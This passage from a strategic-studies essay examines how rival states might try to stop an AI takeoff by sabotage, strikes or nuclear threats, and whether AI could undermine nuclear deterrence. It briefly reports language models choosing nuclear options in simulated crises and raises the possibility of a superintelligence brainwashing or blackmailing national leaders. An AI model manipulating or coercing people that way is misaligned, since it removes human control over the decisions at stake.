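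The pattern is weaker for conventional retaliation. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 although Iran had a large stock of missiles. However, Israel had missile defences, and in the previous year it had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah. An attacker may accept retaliation that it expects to limit and survive.

States considering an attack have also often looked for a partner, usually without success. The United States approached the Soviet Union about acting against China's programme, and the Soviet Union later made a similar approach to the United States. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant and got no encouragement. After the attack on Osirak, Libya sought Iraqi and Soviet help for a raid on Dimona. Israel did get American help against Iran in 2025, which it needed because only the United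 States had bombs heavy enough for Fordow. A state that wanted to stop an American or Chinese takeoff would probably struggle to find a partner willing to share the risk.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so the cases of restraint resemble an AI takeoff more closely than the raids on Iraq and Syria do. But in most of the nuclear cases, a stronger state was worried about a weaker one. This was true of the United States in 1964, the Soviet Union in 1969, and Israel in 1981 and 2007. In a takeoff, a rival that intervened would be attacking a state that was ahead of it. The nuclear cases are therefore more like an attack by a country protecting its own AI monopoly than an attack by a country trying to prevent a rival's.

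The Second World War provides the one good example of governments attacking a project they believed might be ahead of their own. The Allies feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactors. British commandos failed in 1942. A bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in 1944. The Allies were right that a German bomb would be a grave danger, but they learned later that Germany had been nowhere near building one. The attacks did them little political harm because they were already fighting Germany.

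The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Stalin responded by spying on the American programme and rushing to build his own bomb, while his army in Europe gave the United States a reason to be careful. He couldn't have bombed the American nuclear plants. China in 2026 can reach American data centres with missiles, so Stalin's restraint is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would choose.

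AI also differs from nuclear weapons as a target. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state that loses a plant that produces either may need years to rebuild it, whereas a laboratory can copy its AI models in minutes. A nuclear programme also has a recognizable milestone in its first test, although Iran shows that a state can stop just short of testing for years, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

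AI's civilian uses and its development by private companies are two other differences, but they protect it less than they might appear to. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian nuclear power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. Civilian use made those attacks harder to justify but didn't prevent them. No state has bombed a private company's nuclear work in peacetime, mainly because governments have run nearly all the programmes that frightened their enemies.

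The target's regime type could matter more. Every actual strike that Fuhrmann records against a state without nuclear weapons was on a non-democracy. If that pattern carried over to AI, a Chinese laboratory would be at greater risk than an American one. The sample is small, though, and democracies carried out many of the strikes. China's leaders wouldn't necessarily find an American superintelligence less threatening just because the United States is a democracy.

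The most important difference between these nuclear programmes and an AI takeoff is how much the target stands to gain. Robert Johnson could reassure his colleagues because a few Chinese bombs would leave American superiority intact. Nobody could reassure a rival in the same way about a decisive strategic advantage. If the rival's leaders believed a takeoff would give another state that advantage, they might accept risks that Washington and Moscow refused in the 1960s.

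### The Baruch Plan

Before any of these crises, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from mines to reactors, and license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system was working.

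The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

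Both governments continued their nuclear work during the negotiations. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December, five days before the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

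An offer to share control of superintelligence would raise the same question of who goes first. Inspection would also be harder, because a better algorithm is easier to hide than a uranium mine or an enrichment plant. But the rival might be more willing to accept than Stalin, who could refuse because he expected to have his own bomb in a few years. A state facing a fast takeoff might never catch up. The leading state would have to make the offer while it still needed the rival's consent, though, and it would gain less by sharing as it approached a decisive advantage.

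## Nuclear threats for and against intervention

If the leading state won't share control of superintelligence, a nuclear-armed rival can try to make it stop development. The leader's nuclear weapons make an attack dangerous, but the rival may not have to attack. It can demand a halt, put its missiles on alert and hope the leader would rather give up the project than risk nuclear war.

### Why a large strike could turn nuclear

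A government is very unlikely to start a nuclear war over an attack on one data center, but it might mistake an attack on dozens for a nuclear strike. If China fired missiles at American data centers, American officers would have at most half an hour to judge whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads. If the United States attacked Chinese data centers, its bombers would probably strike radars first. China may also use some of its radars and communications links to protect and command its nuclear forces, so its leaders might think that a first strike to destroy those forces had begun and that they would lose any missiles they didn't fire.

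*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) describes how conventional fighting could turn nuclear even if neither side planned it. Commanders may lose control of a nuclear weapon, especially a short-range one that travels with conventional units. Bombing may destroy early-warning systems, which gives both sides a reason to fire first. A state that keeps fighting despite heavy losses also shows how much it cares about the outcome, which makes it more believable that it would launch a nuclear attack.

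If each exchange of conventional strikes had a 5% chance of turning nuclear, one exchange would exceed the 3.5% risk that the attacker could accept in the earlier example. Four exchanges would bring the total risk to about 19%.

### Attacks too small for a nuclear reply

Nobody would believe a threat to answer deleted files with nuclear weapons, because carrying it out would harm the victim far more than the attack did. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that two states able to destroy each other may feel safer starting small fights, because neither wants a large one. Theft, hacking and hidden corruption of research fall below the level at which a nuclear response is credible. No government used force in response to the Russian malware of 2017 or the Nord Stream explosions.

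It is unclear how much an attacker can do before the leader responds violently. Deaths, lasting damage or an obvious culprit would each make a violent response more likely. An attacker can try to avoid one by doing a little at a time, so that no single act seems worth a war. But the leader can respond in kind by sabotaging the attacker's laboratories. It may also become less tolerant as it gets closer to superintelligence, because losing the same files would then do it more harm.

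Nuclear weapons give the leader the most protection against the attacks most likely to stop it. Most of the attacks they don't deter would delay a laboratory by days or months. They are much better at deterring the bombing of most of the leader's large sites, which might delay the leader by a year or more.

### What the nuclear powers say they would do

American doctrine leaves room for a nuclear reply to a large conventional attack. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration referred only to "extreme circumstances" and vital interests, but it refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.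 Under either review, a president could argue that bombing most of the country's data centres did or did not qualify.

Russia loosened its conditions for using nuclear weapons in November 2024. It now reserves the right to use them if a conventional attack critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or if an attack on important state or military sites would disrupt its nuclear forces. Ukraine has since destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers and put several Russian data centres out of action, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. Written conditions like these allow a government to use nuclear weapons but don't commit it to doing so.

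China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, under any circumstances. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear reply to the conventional bombing of Chinese data centres, as well as a nuclear attack to stop an American laboratory. Beijing could not openly threaten such an attack without abandoning a policy it has kept for six decades. The Pentagon doubts the promise, and judged in its 2024 report on China's military that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear strike if a conventional attack endangered its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to a nuclear attack. American planners would therefore be unwise to rely on the promise when planning a large strike, though it makes a nuclear reply to a small one less likely.

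### Threats that leave something to chance

A rival that threatens nuclear war to stop a laboratory is also threatening to destroy itself. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how such a threat can still work. The rival can take a step that makes an unintended war more likely, such as putting its forces on alert, and refuse to reverse it until the other side gives in. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and it doesn't require the rival to claim that it would start a war on purpose.

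Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) compares two nuclear-armed states to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but if the ground is loose and the wind is gusty, one climber can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

How close each side will go depends on what it would lose by giving way. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg expressed this as a "critical risk" in 1959. If a state values getting its way at G, giving way at Y and nuclear war at N, it should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below

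(G − Y) / (G − N).

The table applies the formula to a dispute over an American takeoff, with invented values.

| State | Gets its way | Gives way | Nuclear war | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if stopping only costs it the benefits | 100 | 60 | −900 | 4% |
| United States, if it thinks China would then win the race | 100 | −400 | −900 | 50% |
| China, if it fears decline | 60 | 20 | −940 | 4% |
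| China, if its leaders fear for their survival | 60 | −440 | −940 | 50% |

If both sides knew each other's critical risk, the side with the lower one would give way at once. A crisis drags on because each side is unsure of the other's critical risk and has a reason to exaggerate its own.

Schelling also explained why compelling is usually harder than deterring. A state can deter by announcing a limit and waiting. If it wants to compel, it has to set a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall forever. It also has to say how much compliance is enough, which is harder than saying "don't start", and convince the target that the pressure will end once the target complies. An American president might reasonably wonder whether China, having stopped one laboratory with a nuclear alert, would use the same method over Taiwan.

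### Do nuclear threats work?

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, concluded that nuclear weapons are uniquely poor tools for compelling others. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, examines 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another did what it demanded. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* reports that these threats succeeded 20% of the time when the challenger had nuclear weapons and 32% when it didn't. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and its target didn't, the success rate was only 16%.

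Nuclear-armed states made only about 50 of the threats, so the gap between 20% and 32% could easily be chance and doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. But the figures show no sign of an advantage either. *Standoffs* argues that this is because a challenger rarely has enough at stake to make nuclear use believable. It also argues that leaders hate giving up control, so they seldom take the kind of risks Schelling described.

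By contrast, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his later book, estimates that the superior side is more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one. In the first row of the table, if the United States' payoff from nuclear war were −400 instead of −900, its critical risk would double to 8%.

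The two sides count different things. Kroenig counts who won a crisis, whether or not anyone made a threat. His source data list the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though the United States demanded nothing from the Soviets. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only threats, but few of those were nuclear. Downes and Glaser found a nuclear threat in just 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with a nuclear-armed challenger, and in 17% of Kroenig's cases.

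Kroenig's result also seems fragile. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, reanalyses his data and finds that the link between superiority and victory disappears under other reasonable codings of the cases. It points to a secure second-strike capability instead.

Success rates can also understate the advantage of strong states if those states demand more. The political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are equal, but on average the strong states gain three times as much. A demand to abandon superintelligence would be one of the largest any state has made, so it might fail even if nuclear weapons gave the rival making it considerable leverage.

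Downes and Glaser avoid some of these problems by looking only at cases where a state demanded a change and backed the demand with an open or implied nuclear threat. They found ten such cases since 1945. Three threats plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American alert over Cuba in 1962, and the later of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With only ten cases, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, even if past crises were a good guide to future ones.

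If Kroenig is right, the United States could use nuclear threats to stop a Chinese takeoff more easily than China could use them to stop an American one, because it has roughly six times as many warheads. Downes and Glaser think this difference matters little once each side can destroy everything the other values. Their argument seems stronger than Kroenig's for the United States and China, as long as China's forces can survive an attack, though AI might take that ability away.

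### A rival that fears for its survival

The record of failed threats may be a poor guide to a takeoff, because the states that made them seldom feared for their survival. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons could give a state leverage if the stakes were extremely high and its conventional forces couldn't achieve its aims. They consider that combination very rare, but China would face both conditions if it believed that an American superintelligence would end Communist Party rule. Downes and Glaser add that a state with vital interests at stake is less likely to respect the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. They note that nuclear powers have almost never been in that position.

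The leader would still have to believe that its rival was desperate. Chinese officials have mostly described AI as a tool for factories and hospitals, so a sudden claim that an American laboratory threatened the regime's survival might sound like a bluff. The claim would be more convincing if Beijing had first made it years earlier.

The leading state may also fear for its survival. If the United States believed that China would win the race once American laboratories stopped, both sides in the table would accept a 50% risk of nuclear war. A threat would then be far more dangerous but no more likely to work. China could lower the risk of war that the United States would accept by offering to stop its own laboratories too, provided that the United States could verify that they had stopped.

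Downes and Glaser describe how crises tend to pit determined states against each other, because states that care less give way early. A state leading in AI that has already ignored protests, sanctions and sabotage will therefore probably resist a nuclear threat as well. They think threats work better when they come as a surprise, as with Japan in 1945, but mainly if the threatening state has a large nuclear advantage. An American president who had never imagined that AI research could lead to a nuclear crisis might well reconsider if China made such a threat, but China would not have the overwhelming advantage that the United States had over Japan.

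So fear for survival makes a nuclear threat more believable than the historical record suggests. Such a threat would be most likely to work early in a takeoff, with a limited demand, against a frontrunner that could stop without letting a competitor win.

### Companies, allies and states without nuclear weapons

AI companies have no nuclear weapons, so they depend on their government for protection. A president who would risk nuclear war to defend the country might not do so for one company's research, especially if he didn't trust the company. A company could also ruin a bargain by secretly continuing its research after the president had promised a halt, and Beijing would probably blame the president.

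The United States has promised nuclear protection to allies such as Japan and South Korea, but an enemy may doubt that it would risk its own cities for a data centre in Osaka. The doubt is greater for the United Arab Emirates, which has no such promise but will host a large AI campus for American companies. A rival afraid to hit computers in Texas might hit those in Abu Dhabi, as Iran has done. Allies may also press Washington to accept a deal, because American bases on their soil would be among the first targets in a war.

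A takeoff led by a non-nuclear state would be much easier to stop, because a nuclear-armed rival could bomb the laboratories without fear of nuclear retaliation unless another nuclear power protected that state. The "safe haven" that Tomasik imagined developers fleeing to would therefore be a poor refuge. Non-nuclear states can't compel a nuclear power by themselves, but they could provide inspectors whom both sides trust more than each other's.

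### A crisis step by step

The laboratory in California from the first section gives a way to see how these pressures combine. All the dates and figures are invented.

On day 1, Beijing privately tells Washington that the laboratory must stop using AI to improve AI and must admit Chinese inspectors. The president can give in to a private demand without public humiliation, but Beijing can also drop it with little embarrassment, so it is less convincing than a public one.

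Beijing has set a deadline of day 15, which gives the president two weeks. He needs much of that time to find out what the laboratory is doing and whether other American companies are doing the same. His advisers disagree about whether Beijing would carry out its threat. Some think giving in would invite more demands, and others want to use the time to move the project to a military site.

On day 16, the president partly complies by announcing a pause in the laboratory's largest training runs and offering a tour of one data centre, but refuses to let Chinese inspectors see the code. Satellite pictures show that the site is using less electricity. Beijing had thought Washington equally likely to stop or cheat. An honest government would certainly cut the power, but there is perhaps an 80% chance that a cheating one would also cut it and continue elsewhere. The pictures therefore raise Beijing's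 confidence in the pause only from 50% to 56%.

On day 17, Beijing moves mobile missiles out of their bases and sends submarines to sea, both to show determination and to protect its forces from an American first strike. American commanders would expect the same movements before a Chinese attack, so they raise their own alert level. Each day that both sides stay on alert adds a 0.2% risk of nuclear war through accident or misjudgement.

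On day 18, the president must choose whether to stop the project. If the laboratory needs 30 more days to finish, continuing carries a total risk of 5.8%. This is above the 4% in the first row of the table, so he should stop. If it needs only 20 more days, the risk is 3.9% and he should continue. A compellent threat therefore becomes less effective as the project nears completion. If Beijing had spent ten days checking its evidence before going on alert, its threat would have come too late. Beijing could double the daily risk by taking more provocative steps, which would make the threat work until ten days before completion, but it would run the same extra risk.

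Beijing faces a similar choice. If it fears only decline, its limit is also 4%, and it can't justify staying on alert for 30 days either. Each government then hopes the other will back down first. If Beijing fears for its survival, it can justify staying on alert much longer, but the president may not know that until it is too late to avoid a war.

The best resolution might resemble the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Washington might offer a joint project or a copy of the laboratory's best model. Compliance would be harder to verify than in 1962, when American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles on the decks of departing ships, because photographs could not show that a laboratory had stopped using an algorithm.

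### False warnings and AI

Mistakes are more likely if governments use AI to interpret what a rival is doing. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

A recent incident gives some support to this concern. CNN reported in September 2026 that the American military had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the cargo, and it misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official report. Four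 sources told CNN about the move to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board (Israel National News, *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*). Officials found the error shortly before the operation.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary for The Intercept, claims more than the evidence supports. Its account of the incident relies on a CNN report with anonymous sources. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, which couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. One source said that the report had "almost started a war", but China might only have protested if the ship had been boarded. The chatbot had no connection to nuclear weapons or missile warning, and people caught its mistake. The incident still shows that an AI error can look like ordinary intelligence by the time it reaches the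 people who have to act on it. A false report that a foreign laboratory had begun a takeoff could spread in the same way, and there would be no cargo to inspect to disprove it.

States would have even less time to check for errors about missiles. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is building AI into systems meant to predict an enemy's nuclear launch and into plans to stop it beforehand. On day 17 of the imagined crisis, such a system might mistake China's attempt to protect its missiles for preparations to fire them. Its designers can't train it on real examples, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another.

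AI advisers might also push leaders towards escalation. *Code Red for Humanity?* (Marcus, 2026) cites a study by the strategist Payne in which language models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises and chose the nuclear option in 95% of cases. The models' choices had no real consequences and may depend heavily on the rules of the game, so the figure doesn't show what a government would do. But a president with minutes to decide might give weight to advice from a similar model.

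The United States and China have agreed that AI should never make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss why this is only a starting point, since AI is already beginning to enter command and early warning systems. A president who makes the final decision without AI could still base it on a false warning from one of these systems.

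## Could AI remove a rival's nuclear deterrent?

As long as a rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack, a leader with superintelligence couldn't overthrow the rival's government without risking its own cities. A rival that expects to lose this protection has more reason to act first. In the earlier model of preventive attack, this expected loss is the main reason the rival's later chance of winning would be so low.

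Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces counterforce. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who both work on technology and national security, describe three ways to prevent retaliation. The attacker could destroy the weapons, disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the enemy launches.

### Finding the weapons

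Counterforce was getting easier even without AGI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Lieber attributes this to more accurate missiles, which can threaten hardened silos, and better remote sensing, which makes mobile weapons harder to conceal.

Most of an arsenal stays in known places in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol. An attacker that struck by surprise would have to find only a handful of submarines. Missiles fired from close to the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order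 a reply. But this plan depends on surprise. In the last section's imagined crisis, Beijing sent out its launchers and submarines on day 17, so a leading state that had already frightened its rival would face a much harder search.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellite radar that picks up wakes. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could also keep their submarines in waters near home, where they are easier to protect. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so the attacker would have to find every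 submarine.

Submarines haven't always been safe, though. The US Navy tracked Soviet ones fairly well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. *The Standstill Conundrum*, a 2021 essay in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that new sensors and AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles within 20 to 25 years. According to the essay, all the major nuclear powers would lose the ability to hide these weapons at about the same time if they stay close together in the technology race. A unilateral takeoff would break that condition. At ten times the old pace, the leader could do 20 years of research in two, although it would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

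Finding mobile launchers looks more like a problem AI can already help solve. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and it has plenty of pictures of Chinese launchers from parades in Beijing. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expected the breakthrough to come from combining many sources, such as drone video, hacked computers, phone tracking and informants, and using AI to decide where to look next.

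Fresher information greatly shrinks the area an attacker must hit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres. If the attacker's last sighting is 30 minutes old when its warheads arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, a circle with 16 times the area one warhead covers. If the sighting is 15 minutes old, the circle has only four times the area one warhead covers, and seven warheads with overlapping blasts can cover it. But if the launcher drove twice as fast, each circle would have four times the area.

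Besides faster driving, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe several other cheap countermeasures, including nets over roads, fake launchers, and moving at night or under cloud. A defender can also try to fool the AI itself. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites research on patterned patches that can hide a large military vehicle or aircraft from image-recognition software while covering only a small part of it. The leader could train its software to see through a known pattern, but it might not learn about a new one until the war had started.

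Hiding weapons is also risky. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so might provoke the attack that dispersal is meant to help them survive.

### Disabling command systems

Blocking the order to fire a nuclear weapon would disable it, at least for a while. The American system for warning of an attack and passing on the president's orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and also the hardest to assess, because outsiders don't know how vulnerable these networks are.

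An attacker would have to stay inside the network until the attack, and every extra day increases the risk of discovery. A defender who discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Testing the software on the real network would carry the same risk, so the attacker would have to practise on a model, even though the network's design is secret.

Some forces can retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, to set off retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

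Fearon, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, adds that damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired them. He recommends isolating command networks much more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. A worried government might also let junior commanders fire on their own authority, which would make retaliation more certain but accidents more likely.

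### Missile defence

An attacker that can intercept missiles doesn't need a perfect first strike. Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the plan's viability, but concedes that existing defences are far too weak. The United States has 44 interceptors meant to protect its territory, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage only 11 warheads and would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing at least one.

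AI could help predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, and design lighter interceptors. Pimpale argues that it might also cut costs enough for a superpower to afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. At present costs, a possible American system mentioned by Winter-Levy would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

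Each improvement gives the rival a reason to develop countermeasures, which usually cost less. Decoys cost less than interceptors, and hypersonic missiles can change course in flight. A rival that knows the leader is watching can also stage misleading missile tests so that the leader trains its AI on bad data.

### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

Fearon's chapter in the collection, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", contains the most complete argument that these efforts will fail. He uses "nuclear revolution" to mean that a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To undo this, AGI would have to enable either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to make either possible.

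The first obstacle is complexity. Thousands of sensors, missiles, people and machines would have to work almost perfectly at nearly the same moment, and even the AI's best plan would depend on hardware that breaks. An attacker can make up for ordinary breakdowns by aiming several missiles at each target, but extra missiles don't help against a submarine it hasn't found.

Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate the attack's chance of success, because nobody can rehearse it on the real target. He may overstate the problem for the search for submarines, since a navy can spend a year predicting where enemy submarines are and check its predictions whenever a submarine returns to port. But it can't find out in advance whether all the parts of the attack would work together, or what the surviving officers would do.

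A defender can make the attacker's task harder with decoys, which are inexpensive and don't require AGI to build. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and adds 900 convincing fakes, an attacker that can't tell them apart has ten times as many targets to destroy.

If an admiral chooses a submarine's route at random, such as by privately flipping a coin, even a superintelligence cannot predict it. But this protection is narrow, because an attacker that can see the submarine does not need to predict its route.

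A state that no longer trusts its missiles can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and a desperate government might smuggle small bombs into the leading state's cities. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. These options all take time to prepare, and bombs hidden abroad would be very hard to keep secret and safe.

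Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what even a small nuclear arsenal can do. The country has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its bombs. The example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because North Korea's artillery near Seoul helped deter an American attack in 1994, 12 years before its first nuclear test. But it does show that a huge economic advantage doesn't make a well-armed state easy to conquer.

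Fearon concludes that getting AGI first would not bring a military leap large enough to justify extreme measures, including attacks on a rival's project.

### Geist on sensors and deception

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further than Fearon. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he argues that some of the searching a disarming strike requires may be impossible for any computer. The difficulty is sensor fusion, the combining of reports from different sensors into one picture of what is where.

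In a simplified case, three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, and the attacker must work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. There are about 13 trillion ways to match them. With 20 vehicles, the number has 37 digits. For three or more sensors, no known method is guaranteed to find the best match quickly in every case. Missing and false detections make the matching harder.

That doesn't prove AI would fail, because programs often find good approximate answers to problems of this type, and a clear photograph can rule out most of the possible matches at once. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. The mathematical difficulty matters more for an attacker that needs to be right about every weapon than for one that can tolerate a few mistakes.

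Geist also argues that AI could help a defender deceive an attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" with the fear that it will reveal everything. A defender could use AI to produce fake radio traffic, forged images and misleading radar signals, and to choose the mixture most likely to confuse the attacker. In a unilateral takeoff, however, the attacker would have much better AI, so the defender would have to fool an opponent that was also better at detecting deception.

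### How reliable a strike would have to be

Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability and for 600 weapons, roughly the number the Pentagon estimated China had in 2024.

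| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that at least one of 100 survives | Chance that at least one of 600 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 45% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% | 6% |

Missile defence can improve the attacker's odds. If the attacker destroys 99% of the rival's weapons and its defences intercept 90% of the rest, each weapon has only a 0.1% chance of getting through, as in the third row of the table.

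But the failures wouldn't be independent. Suppose the 100 weapons are on five submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each submarine. The chance that anything survives falls from 63% to about 5%, but if any weapons did survive, there would be at least 20. A single failure can also spoil many attacks. A spy might warn the defender, or the attacker's software might have learned to recognize the wrong kind of launcher. If there is a 10% chance of such a failure, the attacker can't be more than 90% confident of success, however accurate its missiles are.

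How many surviving weapons it would take to deter an attacker is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a strike that destroys 90% of an arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. He says the American government, however, has long tried to limit the damage from a nuclear war, because it considers losing two cities very different from losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, reports that optimists expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. A leading state might accept more risk if it thought its rival was about to attack anyway.

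### How long it would take

Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to turn a large enough lead in AI into the means to disarm a rival. He puts his scenario in the mid-2030s and assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work but isn't necessarily superintelligent. He considers only whether a strike is technically feasible, not whether a government would order one.

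If he is right, a software takeoff could finish in months while the rival kept its deterrent for years. The rival would probably see much of the preparation, since 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide. However, Pimpale suggests that a leader might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space. During those years the rival could build decoys and more missiles. Because it could still threaten the leader, it would have less need to attack at the first sign of a takeoff.

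Some improvements would be much faster and harder to see. If AI suddenly got better at analysing images and signals that the United States already collects, China might not notice. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods in which the leading state improves faster than its rivals adapt. Even then, the leading state's armed forces would have to test the new methods and change their plans, and a president would have to trust AI analysis that appeared to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon.

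### Unlisted routes and peaceful dominance

All these arguments cover methods that people have already thought of. A superintelligence might find a new one. A 19th-century admiral could have listed every known way to sink a battleship without thinking of aircraft. Fearon replies that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence would be adequate, so there is no point in discussing policy. He accepts that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

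That is a fair complaint about the debate, but it doesn't make the unknown methods less likely. His list of obstacles is good evidence about what AI somewhat more capable than people could do, but weaker evidence about AI far more capable than people. The leader would still have to build whatever the AI invented, unless the invention was software or a way to manipulate people.

The leader might also dominate its rivals without disarming them. Winter-Levy doubts that it could force them to give up anything vital. He notes that the United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's but limited influence over Russia, and that sanctions and cyberattacks have a poor record against nuclear states. But a leader with a booming economy could instead win over a rival's allies and customers with cheap goods, medicines and weapons. The rival would struggle to make a credible nuclear threat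 in response, because no single step would be worth a war. A secure arsenal may therefore protect a government from invasion but not from losing almost all its influence abroad.

Fearon expects AGI to make propaganda more effective and societies more divided, but he thinks it fanciful that AGI could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. If it could, the leader in AI might overthrow a nuclear-armed government without firing a shot. One-party states that already worry about foreign influence may take this possibility more seriously than Fearon does.

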